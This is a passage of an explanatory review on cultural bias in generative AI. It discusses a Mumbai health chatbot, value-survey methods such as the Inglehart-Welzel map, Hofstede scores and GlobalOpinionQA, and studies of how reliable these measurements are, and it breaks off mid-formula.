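# Cultural values in explainable AI and the evaluation of generative models

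## What do culture, explanation and cultural bias mean in this research?

Generative models are AI systems that write text or make pictures on request. They learn from huge collections of human writing and images, in which some cultures appear far more often than others. Cultural bias means systematically favoring the values, knowledge or customs of some cultures over others, and it can occur in a model or in a study of one. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that tries to make an AI system's outputs or inner workings understandable to people. Cultural bias and XAI are connected because methods for looking inside a model can help locate its cultural bias, and because people's own cultures may shape which explanations they accept.

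### A chatbot in Mumbai

Deva, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *Kya family planning after marriage hoti hai?*, studied a reproductive-health chatbot for women in an underserved migrant community in Mumbai. The Myna Mahila Foundation, a Mumbai non-governmental organisation, had built it on a preview version of GPT-4. The women wrote in Hinglish, which is Hindi in Roman script mixed with English, and the researchers read 2,118 pairs of questions and answers. One woman wrote that she was newly married and did not want to get pregnant yet, but her family was pressuring her to have children, and she asked what to do. The chatbot replied with methods of preventing pregnancy and did not address how to handle her family, which was what she had asked. *OpenBloom* (2026), a paper on another reproductive-health tool, describes the Mumbai chatbot's contraception advice as individualistic and inattentive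 to decisions that families make together.

Many users also had trouble with the wording. A doctor on the project noticed that the chatbot called a doctor "swaasthya seva pradaata", a formal Hindi phrase meaning roughly "health service provider", and warned that people would not understand it. The phrase appeared in health advice, not in an explanation of the model, but an explanation in equally formal Hindi would have had the same problem. Other replies needed explaining. When a user asked how important her job was for family planning, the chatbot answered about its own role. The researchers traced this to a translation step that had turned "my job" into "your job", but the user saw only the odd reply.

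GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the case illustrates the problems but does not show how common they are today. Some of the problems lie outside the model, so a better language model would not fix them. Hameed, Umar and colleagues (2025), in *Koyi Sawaal Nahi Hai*, gave a maternal-health chatbot to 48 pregnant women in Lahore and found that it was designed as if each user were literate, had a private phone and made her own decisions. In that setting, households share phones and families decide on care together.

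### How a language model computes an answer

A language model repeatedly takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. The program replaces each token with a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers using weights set during training, and mixes in information from the surrounding text, so the list for "bank" comes out differently after "river" than after "savings". The numbers a layer produces are called its activations, and unlike the weights, they change with every input.

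After the last layer, the model computes one score *z* for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

The sum runs over all tokens *j*, and *T* is a setting called temperature. Suppose the text so far is "The bride wore" and the only possible next tokens are "white", "red" and "gold", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. At T = 2 they flatten to about 51, 31 and 19 percent. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

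Training adjusts a model's weights so that continuations common in the training text get higher scores, and further training on human judgments of the model's replies shifts the scores again. If most of the weddings in the text were American, "white" gets the highest score for the color of a bride's dress, even though nobody wrote a rule that brides wear white. A reader who sees one reply sees "white" and can't tell that "red" had a probability of 24 percent, which is one reason researchers ask a model the same question many times.

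### Kinds of explanation

Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, tie interpretability to understanding how a model made a decision and explainability to understanding why, though they note that the field uses the two words inconsistently. The more practical division is between models simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree, and opaque models that need a separate explanation after training. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, report that these after-the-fact explanations dominate what designers offer to lay users. The main kinds look like this, with invented examples based mostly on the newly married woman's question:

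- Feature importance assigns each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. Here "pregnant" might score high and "family" close to zero.
- A saliency map shades the parts of an image that counted most. If a classifier labels a photograph "wedding", the map might glow over a white dress.
- A counterfactual names a change to the input that would have changed the output: had she left out that she did not want a pregnancy yet, the chatbot would have written about her relatives.
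- A rationale is an explanation in words that the model writes for its own answer, such as "I listed contraceptives because you want to delay pregnancy."
- The study of internal parts looks at the activations themselves, for instance to find a unit that responds to text about in-laws and to test whether switching it off alters the advice.

These five kinds of explanation serve different people. Paterakis and colleagues describe engineers who hand over a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have given a clear explanation, while the decision-makers who receive it want to know how the prediction would change if they intervened, which the list does not show. A rationale is the easiest of the five to read and perhaps the easiest to over-trust, because the model generates it token by token, like any other text, and it may not reflect what actually produced the answer. Researchers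 call a rationale faithful when it does.

Research on culture was slow to examine models' internal states. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, surveyed 90 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found none on culture that examined them. The papers treated models as black boxes and compared their inputs with their outputs.

### Culture and its stand-ins

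Peters and Carman define culture as the attitudes, values, beliefs and behaviours that a group shares and passes from one generation to the next. That is adequate as a working definition, but there are many others; a count from 1952 found 164. None of the papers that Adilazuarda and colleagues surveyed explicitly defined culture. Instead, the dataset each paper used determined what "culture" meant in it. Adilazuarda and colleagues call these substitutes for a definition proxies. Demographic proxies specify whose culture is being studied (such as a country, religion or age group), and semantic proxies specify which part of it (such as food, etiquette or values). A study of festivals in Indonesia, for example, uses country as a demographic proxy and festivals as a semantic one.

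Nationality is a convenient proxy for culture because surveys and statistics come by country. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) is typical. It gives GPT-5 and other models a standard values questionnaire and adds up how far their scores lie from those of six countries. The result is a distance from national averages, which don't show how much values vary within a country. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, pooled 558 studies of values such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power, and found that about 80 percent of the variation lay within countries. Occupation, social class and political freedom looked like more promising boundaries between cultures. The study's data points were sample averages, which left out differences between the individuals in each sample. That may be part of why country accounts for even less of the variation in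 individual answers. In the original data of Geert Hofstede, whose framework all 558 studies used, it accounted for 4.2 percent.

Countries still matter. The 80 percent figure concerns one family of values, and Taras and colleagues say that country may be the best proxy for other things, such as language, customs or artifacts. Laws certainly vary by country, so a chatbot that has to state the age of consent needs information about the country far more than about the user's values.

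Language is the other common choice. Of the 90 papers in the survey by Adilazuarda and colleagues, 37 used region, 35 used language and 17 used both. But many cultures can share a language. The women who tested the Mumbai chatbot mostly spoke Hindi but differed in religion and custom. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) point out in *Culture is Not Trivia* that language labels also tend to mean the standard variety. A test in textbook Hindi would have missed much of what went wrong in Mumbai, where users wrote Hinglish with local terms and irregular spelling.

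A researcher can avoid group labels by asking each person about their values. Gupta, Parra and Dennehy (2021), in *Questioning Racial and Gender Bias in AI-based Recommendations*, did this with 387 people in the United States. Those who leaned toward collectivism were more likely to say they would question a biased recommendation. Giving every participant the same American score would have hidden this difference. But culture is supposed to be something a group has, and Taras and colleagues object that an individual's value score, with no known group that shares it, is closer to a measure of personality.

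Adilazuarda and colleagues found that studies sorting people by ethnicity or race usually examine how models stereotype or mistreat a group, and seldom what the group's culture consists of. The studies' categories also follow Western debates about diversity, so caste, which matters a great deal in India, rarely appears.

All four proxies give an outsider's view. Anthropologists would call this a thin description, of the form "people of type X do Y". A thick description includes people's own account of why they do it, and is much harder to turn into a benchmark. Zhou and colleagues reviewed the limitations reported in 57 papers on culture and language technology. In about 37 percent of the papers, the researchers acknowledged that their proxy was too narrow or too coarse.

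### Individualist, collectivist and WEIRD

People in individualist cultures often see themselves as independent of others, while people in collectivist cultures often see themselves as closely connected to others. Psychologists have used this contrast for decades, and many studies of explanation rely on it, including studies of whether people explain behaviour by inner states or outside circumstances.

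Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues (2025), in *Individualism–Collectivism*, found that Hofstede's widely used country scores substantially overstate individualism in English-speaking countries and collectivism in East Asia. They built replacement scores from nationally representative surveys covering 102 countries and territories. A study that uses Hofstede's scores to choose the United States and Japan as opposite poles may therefore have a weaker contrast than the researchers assume.

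WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) introduced the term in *The weirdest people in the world?* to describe the populations from which behavioural scientists had drawn most of their samples while making claims about humans in general. These populations make up about 12 percent of the world's people, according to Peters and Carman. WEIRD countries tend to be individualist, but individualism describes how people see themselves, while WEIRD describes who ends up in studies. Peters and Carman use both terms and warn against treating either as the essence of a culture, because people within each group differ and the labels can themselves become stereotypes.

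### Three faults under one name

"Cultural bias" in a model can mean that its values lean one way, as when the reply to the newly married woman treated contraception as a matter for her alone. It can also mean that the model's knowledge is missing or wrong. Asked about the proper age for first sex, the same chatbot said that the legal age varies by country and is usually between 16 and 18. In India, it is 18. When another user asked in colloquial Hindi why she could not get pregnant, the system misinterpreted her question as being about why a baby would not stop crying. The phrase can also mean stereotyped portrayal, as when an image model gives every Mexican man a sombrero.

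These faults call for different evidence. A wrong age of consent can be checked against the correct one. A lean in values can only be identified by comparison with a particular population, and it may be intentional. The chatbot told users that family planning is not solely a woman's responsibility because the Myna foundation wanted it to support women's agency, regardless of local opinion. A stereotype can be a problem even when the detail is accurate for some members of the group. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions in sorting more than 375 papers, with separate categories for predicting a population's survey answers, acting on its values, knowing facts about it and avoiding harm to it.

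Collecting cultural facts to fill gaps in knowledge can also make stereotyping worse. Some projects mine the web for statements of the form "in group X, people believe Y". Zhou and colleagues argue that this method can only yield stereotypes. For example, saying "pop" for a fizzy drink marks a speaker as a Midwesterner, but the widespread idea that Midwesterners say "pop" is a separate piece of culture, and online discussion mostly records the idea. Their claim that the method yields only stereotypes seems too strong, since what people repeat about a group may also be true, but the mined text alone can't show whether it is.

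### Bias in the research

A study can be culturally biased even if the model it examines is not. In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey, Manvi S and colleagues (2025) tested the Myna foundation's chatbot, by then called Myna Bolo, on 330 single-question items about sexual and reproductive health. The items came from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with scoring rules that OpenAI developed with physicians. The chatbot answered 244, and the automatic grader scored these answers consistently low. Asked whether a woman may breastfeed in public, Myna Bolo replied that India has no law against it and suggested a shawl for privacy. The grader marked this down because the scoring rule required a mention of American law. It also marked down an answer about which fish are safe in pregnancy because the answer named rohu and katla, which are common in India, instead of fish sold in the United States.

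Someone reading only the scores would conclude that the chatbot was poor. It is less clear how much the rules contributed to the low scores, because the paper presents selected examples without counting them, and two of its authors judged the answers. Not all the examples are convincing. A woman two weeks after giving birth wrote that she was depressed and crying every day, and asked about therapy and medicines. Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and seeing a doctor. The rule required examples of antidepressants. There may be good reason for a chatbot not to name prescription drugs, but it is hard to attribute such a thin reply to culture.

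Samples are the other common source of cultural bias. Peters and Carman reviewed 206 studies in which people judged AI explanations and found that most had tested only Western participants. They argue that a narrow sample is acceptable if researchers limit their conclusions to the people they tested, but most of these studies drew conclusions about users in general.

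## How do value surveys place a language model among human cultures?

Researchers need a record of what people in many cultures value before they can say that a model's values lean toward one culture. Most use the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated international survey that began in 1981. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) reports that the latest wave covers 66 countries and territories, with more than 1,000 respondents in each. Respondents say, for example, how important God is in their lives and whether abortion can be justified. Researchers give a language model the same questions and answer options.

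The Inglehart-Welzel map, named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, reduces ten of the survey's hundreds of questions to two axes. One axis runs from traditional values (religion, obedience, conventional family norms) to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values (a concern with economic and physical security) to self-expression values such as tolerance, gender equality and political participation. Each country is a point on the map, and a model can be added by converting its answers into coordinates.

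### From ten answers to a point

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) shows how to use value surveys to place OpenAI's GPT models among human cultures. The version published in PNAS Nexus in 2024 covers five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o.

The human data combine the World Values Survey with the European Values Study, which asks the same questions, for a total of 393,536 sets of answers from 2005 to 2022. The ten questions concern happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, the most important goals for the country, and the qualities that children should learn at home. Excluding five countries that lacked valid answers to at least one question left 107 countries and territories.

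Some of these questions have a ten-point scale and others only three or four options, so the next step is to standardize the answers by subtracting each question's average and dividing by its standard deviation. An answer of +1 is then one standard deviation above average, whatever the original scale.

Each respondent now has ten standardized numbers, many of which are correlated. People who say that God is very important to them, for instance, are also more likely to say that abortion is never justifiable. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses these correlations to describe the respondents with fewer numbers. The first component, PC1, is the weighted sum of the ten answers that varies most from person to person. PC2 is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with PC1, that captures the most remaining variation. Tao and colleagues then rotated the two axes so that each depends heavily on some questions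 and little on the rest, which makes them easier to interpret. Together the two components capture 39 percent of the variation in the ten answers, so the map omits most of the differences between respondents.

A last step stretches and shifts the scores to fit the published version of the map:

x = 1.81 · PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 · PC2 − 0.01

Suppose a model's answers give PC1 = 1.5 and PC2 = −0.5. Then x = 2.715 + 0.38, or about 3.10, and y = −0.805 − 0.01, or about −0.82. This places the model far toward self-expression and somewhat toward tradition. A hypothetical country at (1.10, 0.68) would be 2.00 away horizontally and 1.50 vertically, so the straight-line distance would be 2.5. Tao and colleagues use this distance to measure cultural bias.

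A country's point is the average of its respondents' scores. To place a model, Tao and colleagues opened each prompt with "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question" and asked for a bare score or option. They set the temperature to zero, so the model nearly always gave its most probable answer, and varied the wording instead, replacing "human being" with "person", "individual" or "world citizen". They then applied the same standardization, weights and rescaling to the model's answers as to the human ones.

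When prompted to respond as an average human being, GPT-4o gave answers close to those of an average Finn. Its point was 0.20 from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's. GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden, at a distance of 0.24, and was 5.14 from Jordan. All five models leaned toward self-expression, but they differed on the traditional-secular axis, where GPT-4o was more secular and GPT-4-turbo more traditional. Tao and colleagues suggest several causes, including English prompts, skewed training text and the values of American developers, but their experiment can't separate the effects of each.

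### Naming the country

Researchers tested a remedy called cultural prompting or country prompting, which tells the model to answer as a particular person, for example an average human being born and living in Thailand. The table shows how far the models were from the 107 countries on average, with and without this prompting.

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries that came closer |
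|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

For the three newer models, country prompting closed between 35 and 39 percent of the average gap, though its effect varied widely by country. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But prompting can worsen the fit where the default was already close, as it did for Finland (0.20 to 2.43) and Switzerland (0.45 to 2.48). The distance from Taiwan, which was not close to begin with, also rose, from 2.40 to 3.94.

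A better-worded prompt helps only up to a point. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a software search for the best prompt wording for GPT-OSS:120B, an open-weight model. The paper reports large gains for many African-Islamic, South Asian and Latin American countries, but also that the optimized prompts still failed for some countries.

### The map in 2026

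Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested four models newer than GPT-4o on 40 countries: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They built the axes from the same ten questions as Tao and colleagues but weighted the components equally, so their distances are on a different scale. On that scale, the average country is 0.40 from the center of the map.

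With no country named, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 from the countries' real positions, which is worse than the 0.40 error from always guessing the center of the map. Naming the country cut the average error by 61 to 71 percent, to between 0.153 for Gemini and 0.238 for Qwen. This looks like a big improvement on the GPT-4 generation, but some of it may come from the different countries and method. Daryani and colleagues asked for the percentage of a population that would choose each option, while Tao and colleagues had the model play one person.

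The remaining errors vary by country, averaging 0.09 for Iran and 0.40 for Thailand. Four of the five worst-placed countries were in East and Southeast Asia. These include Japan and South Korea, which both have plenty of text on the web, so a lack of training data probably doesn't fully explain the errors. Three of the four models, all but Gemini, still placed countries too far toward self-expression. Claude also understated the differences between countries, reproducing only 65 percent of the real spread on the traditional-secular axis. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) found the lean toward self-expression in every model they could place, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the individual coordinates were noisy.

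Daryani and colleagues focused mainly on change over time. Ten of their countries had moved steadily in one direction since about 2000, and the models typically reproduced between 45 and 68 percent of that movement. When the prompt named no year, Claude's picture of a country best matched a survey that was on average seven years older than the latest one. Naming the year of the latest survey made almost no difference.

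How the prompt mentions the country also matters. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, gave four models 101 WVS questions in seven languages and compared three prompts. These said that the user came from a country, told the model to answer as if it came from there, or asked it to predict how someone from there would answer. For GPT-5.4, the distance from the human answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.34 to 0.336, 0.313 and 0.270 respectively. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B also did best when asked to predict, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well with all three prompts.

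The gains were largest on religion and small or negative on trust in institutions and democracy. They were larger for countries such as Jordan and Egypt, and smallest for Britain, Canada and the United States. GPT-4o similarly improved on Jordan and got worse on Finland. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that models handle large, familiar contrasts between countries better than subtle ones.

### Hofstede's six dimensions

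The psychologist Geert Hofstede's Values Survey Module is the main alternative to the map. It has 24 questions and produces six scores: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity (roughly, competition over care), uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. Each score combines four questions:

score = λ₁(Q₁ − Q₂) + λ₂(Q₃ − Q₄) + C

Here the Qs are average answers, λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that come with the survey, and C shifts the result into a convenient range. For one item, respondents rate how important it is to have a boss they can respect, from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance). Only differences between answers count, so a respondent who answers 2 to everything scores C on every dimension.

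Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, gave the questionnaire to ten models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones. The models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5, so these results also describe an earlier generation. Each model played an average person from each of 20 countries, in each of 20 languages. The models' scores bunched near the middle of nearly every scale whatever country they played, while the real countries' scores were well spread out. The formula may explain part of this, if the models gave similar answers to most questions.

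India was the country closest to the middle, so the bunching made it look like the one the models matched best. Sukiennik and colleagues corrected for this with a deviation ratio, which divides a country's distance from the global average by the model's distance from that country. A ratio of 1 means that the model and the global average were equally far from the country. The United States scored 1.99, followed by Germany at 1.13, Japan at 1.03, and India and Spain at 1.02. The other 15 countries, three quarters of the total, scored below 1, which means that the global average was closer to them than the models were. Bangladesh had the lowest ratio, at 0.59.

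The Chinese models also matched the United States better than they matched China. Across the 20 countries, the ratio rose with the amount of web content in the country's main language, but the United States is so far ahead of the rest on both that it may account for much of the correlation. The target is also open to doubt, because Sukiennik and colleagues treated Hofstede's published country scores as the truth, and Akaliyski and colleagues found that those scores overstate American individualism and East Asian collectivism.

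### Comparing whole distributions

The map and the Hofstede scores are both based on averages, which can hide disagreement within a country. Suppose half of a country's respondents answer 1 on a five-point question and the other half answer 5, while a model always answers 3. Both averages are 3, although no respondent chose the model's answer.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, avoided this by comparing the full set of answers. They put together GlobalOpinionQA, which has 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the WVS and from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. For each question they recorded the probability that a model gives to each option and the share of people in a country who chose it. The similarity between model *m* and country *c* is then an average over *n* questions:

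S(m, c) = (1/n) Σ [1 − JSD(P_m, P_c)]

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how far each of two distributions is from the midpoint between them. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common. In the divided country, the distance would be 1 and the similarity 0.

One weakness of this distance is that it ignores the order of the options, so it treats "agree" and "strongly disagree" as equally far from "strongly agree". Liu and colleagues instead used the Wasserstein distance, which counts how many steps along the scale people would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the divided country, everyone is two steps from the model's answer out of a possible four, so the score is 0.5.

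Durmus and colleagues tested a single model from Anthropic. By default, its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but much more one-sided. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Russians chose it. Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of human-feedback training and found no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled, although Tao and colleagues partly attribute GPT-3.5-turbo's cultural leaning to such training.

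Asking the model how someone from a given country would respond made its answers more similar to that country's, sometimes by caricaturing the people there. For example, when asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, about 31 percent of Russians called it unacceptable and 42 percent acceptable. When prompted to answer as a Russian would, the model assigned 73.9 percent to unacceptable and 0.5 percent to acceptable, and generated the explanation that most Russians would object because of Orthodox Christianity and traditional family values.

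Liu and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison with newer models, which they asked to state the percentages directly. GPT-5 did best, averaging 0.862 out of 1 across the 66 countries. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt, and for most countries the average of all the human answers matched more closely than the model did. Sukiennik and colleagues had found much the same with different questions and a different formula.

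### Does the language of the prompt matter?

Durmus and colleagues found that asking a model questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring out values it might have absorbed from text in those languages. Its answers to questions in Russian were more similar to American opinion than to Russian opinion. In one case, when asked in Turkish whether people may publicly call for violent protests, the model gave an answer defending free speech, although 57 percent of people in Turkey would let the government stop such statements. When asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, the model chose the majority's option.

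Liu and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion, finding that switching to the country's language raised the score in over 82 percent of 240 cases. Both results can hold, because Durmus and colleagues asked whether the model's answers became *most* similar to the target country's, while Liu and colleagues asked whether they became *more* similar. A score can rise while another country's remains higher. The gains also look small for GPT-5, the newest model in the study. Its score for China rose from 0.835 to 0.860 when the questions were in Chinese, but to 0.895 when they stayed in English and the prompt told the model to answer as a Chinese person. For Germany, switching to German made no real difference.

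Most other evidence also favors naming the country over only prompting in its language. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested ten models in 11 languages and found that asking for an explicit cultural perspective improved the match with human answers more than changing the prompt language did. Combining the two was no better than naming the culture in an English prompt. Even then, the models stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. In the tests by Wedgwood and colleagues, changing the language alone moved three of the four models slightly away from the human answers.

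The language of a question changes a model's answers, but mostly not toward the values of the people who speak it. *Clash of Languages* (November 2026) examined political questions on 14 topics in 16 languages and compared the shifts in answers between languages with the speakers' values in the World Values Survey. No correlation on any topic remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Tao and colleagues also point out that many people have to write in English at work but would still like to express their own values.

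### What should a model match?

Wedgwood and colleagues say explicitly that a high alignment score should not be read as a good one, because their benchmark measures how close a model comes to survey answers, not whether it should. Tao and colleagues warn that a model's survey answers may not predict what it does in ordinary conversations, which is why some researchers use everyday scenarios instead. Anyone who wants to correct a model's cultural bias must still decide what to correct it toward.

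The simplest target for a model is the country's average. A chatbot usually gives one answer, and if it has to assume something about a stranger from Jordan, the typical Jordanian view will be wrong less often than the typical Finnish one. Some scoring methods reward the typical answer. Wedgwood and colleagues have the model pick one option and compare it with the full range of human answers. The median answer gets the best possible score on questions with ordered options, and the most popular answer does on the others.

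The objection to matching a country's typical answer is that it leaves out everyone who disagrees. If 60 percent of a country answers yes to a question, the model answers yes every time, and the other 40 percent never see their view. The majority may also be prejudiced. GlobalOpinionQA asks whether men make better business executives than women and whether employers should favor natives over immigrants when jobs are scarce. In a country where most people agree with the first, a model that matched them would favor that view even when a woman asked it for career advice.

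Matching the spread of opinion represents minority views. It is clearly the right target when someone uses a model to estimate survey results, because there is a correct answer to compare with. It makes less sense for advice. A model that sampled its answers in proportion to the population would, by chance, tell some women that men make better executives and tell others the opposite. It could instead report that about three in ten Russians object to sex before marriage and four in ten do not, but it would then be describing opinions rather than giving one. Liu and colleagues propose the average distribution of all human answers as the ideal, since no model can match every country at once. Someone would still have to decide whether Uruguay should count as much as India, and the average would still include prejudices that are common worldwide.

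The third position is that a model should match neither. A view's popularity is little evidence that it is right, and developers often have reasons to depart from local opinion. The Myna foundation, for example, wanted its chatbot to support women's agency even if their communities disapproved. Durmus and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained partly on principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But someone has to choose the principles, and people from the cultures that the models match worst may have had little say in them. Staying neutral is also hard. When asked about sex between unmarried adults, Anthropic's model mostly answered "depends on the situation" by default. Someone who believes such sex is always wrong would see even this cautious-sounding answer as taking a side.

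The case for matching neither seems strongest when a user asks for help with her own life. The newly married woman in Mumbai had told the chatbot what she wanted and what her family wanted. An accurate average of Indian views on childbearing would have shown only that many families want children soon, which the chatbot could already read in her message. It would not have helped the chatbot suggest how she might talk to her family.

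## Are survey-based scores of a model's values reliable?

A model's position on a cultural map means little if it changes when a researcher reorders the answer options. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Reliable scores can still be invalid. For example, a model that answers 10 to every question on a ten-point scale is consistent, but its answers reveal nothing about its values.

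Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind surveys of models:

- Stability: a model's cultural leaning stays the same when only the form of the question changes.
- Extrapolability: a match with a culture on a few issues predicts a match on others.
- Steerability: a prompt can make a model answer like people from a chosen culture.

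The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, which newer models have since replaced. In most experiments, they averaged three runs at temperature zero.

### The same question in a different layout

Khan and colleagues tested the stability of models' answers on 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in 15 countries had answered. In one comparison, they reversed the order of the options. For a question about how important religion is in the respondent's life, option 1 was "very important" in one version and "not at all important" in the other. In a separate comparison, the models replied with either the number of an option or its full text. These changes significantly affected every model's answers, and the effect was often larger than the standard deviation between countries' average human answers in the same data, which was 0.114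 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found an even larger effect when it flipped the answer scale. Models' average answers moved by about 0.20 out of 1 because the models favored options later in the list. People also respond to the order of options, but usually only modestly.

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared opinion questions with factual ones, using Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. They varied the prompts and computed the share of versions that produced a model's most common answer. This averaged 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinion questions, and prompt changes had their largest effect on World Values Survey items. For opinion questions, the share was 0.888 when the instructions were paraphrased, 0.743 when the spacing and separators changed, and 0.328 when the options were reordered.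 The reordering result needs some caution because the share was only 0.485 even for factual questions, where a model that can answer correctly should choose the same answer in any position. Either the models were weak or the scoring didn't properly track the options that had moved.

Temperature also affects survey-based scores. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) measured the average squared gap between four small models' answers and human averages. When Mistral 7B gave reasons before each answer, its gap from the United States was 0.188 at temperature zero and 0.022 at a temperature of 0.7. For comparison, the gap between the United States and Britain was 0.009, and between Germany and Iran 0.069. Raising the temperature therefore took the model from looking unlike any country in the comparison to looking almost like a Western one.

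Khan and colleagues also looked for values in the models' decisions. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters for technology jobs in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, to produce 600 pairs. The models then rated the letters under different conditions. Changing the number of points on the rating scale had small effects (0.031 to 0.088). Asking for reasons had a much larger effect on the preference between long-term and short-term orientation (0.770), but almost no effect on power distance (0.015).

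This experiment is weaker evidence than the results from reversing the options. Khan and colleagues also changed the model's role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach, and a job applicant may sensibly want something different from a letter. The prompt that asked for reasons was also confusing, because it asked for them before the rating but its answer template put the rating first.

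Leaving out a neutral option can change a survey's conclusion. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality, based on its choices between two outcomes. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, for every pair of 11 countries. On a four-point scale without a middle, it favored some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that option every time. Khan and colleagues conclude that the apparent bias depended on the format. But a neutral option may also let a model avoid revealing a preference it has, so the five-point result doesn't show that GPT-4o has no such bias.

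However, *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites earlier work that found models somewhat more consistent across versions of value questions, though not on controversial topics.

### From a few values to the rest

To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues had each model answer Hofstede's questionnaire as a typical person from each of 13 countries, for 65 countries in total. They grouped countries with similar scores on all six dimensions, then regrouped them using every smaller set of dimensions. They compared the groupings using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

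The agreement was close to chance with only a few dimensions and rose above 0.8 with more. Some of that rise is automatic, because five of the six dimensions contain most of the information used to form the full grouping.

The real countries' scores followed the same pattern, so the result is a reason for caution about cultural dimensions in general more than evidence of a fault in the models. A researcher can't infer how indulgent a country or model is from how individualist it is. The experiment also assigned each country to only one model, so differences between models could be mistaken for differences between countries.

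### Answering for a country

To test steerability, Khan and colleagues told the models to answer the 180 questions as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. The average distance between a model's answers and the human answers from that country was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries' answers. A prompt that software had optimized using half of the questions and human answers reduced this ratio to 1.94, and to 1.38 for the best model. Even with that prompt, a country's answers were closer on average to those of a random other country than to those of a model imitating its people.

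This is compatible with Tao and colleagues' finding that, for most countries, naming the country in the prompt brought GPT-4o much closer to it. Tao and colleagues measured whether the prompt moved the model closer, while Khan and colleagues measured whether it ended up as close as another human population, so a model can move toward Jordan and still be further from it than Brazil is.

The ratio of 6.14 may also be too harsh, because each country's answers are presumably averages over many people, while a model gave single answers. A Jordanian with strong opinions would be far from the Jordanian average too. The comparison would be fairer if it included individual human respondents.

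### Noise and signal in twelve models

Nguyen and Ahmad measured the noise in the map directly. They gave twelve models the ten questions that Tao and colleagues had used, repeating each question with 30 instructions placed before it, one at a time. Each instruction combined one of ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being" or "a typical person", with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. The combative versions asked for blunt, decisive answers. Each model also answered one prompt ten times with different random seeds, which are numbers that determine a program's random choices.

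For each model and question, they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

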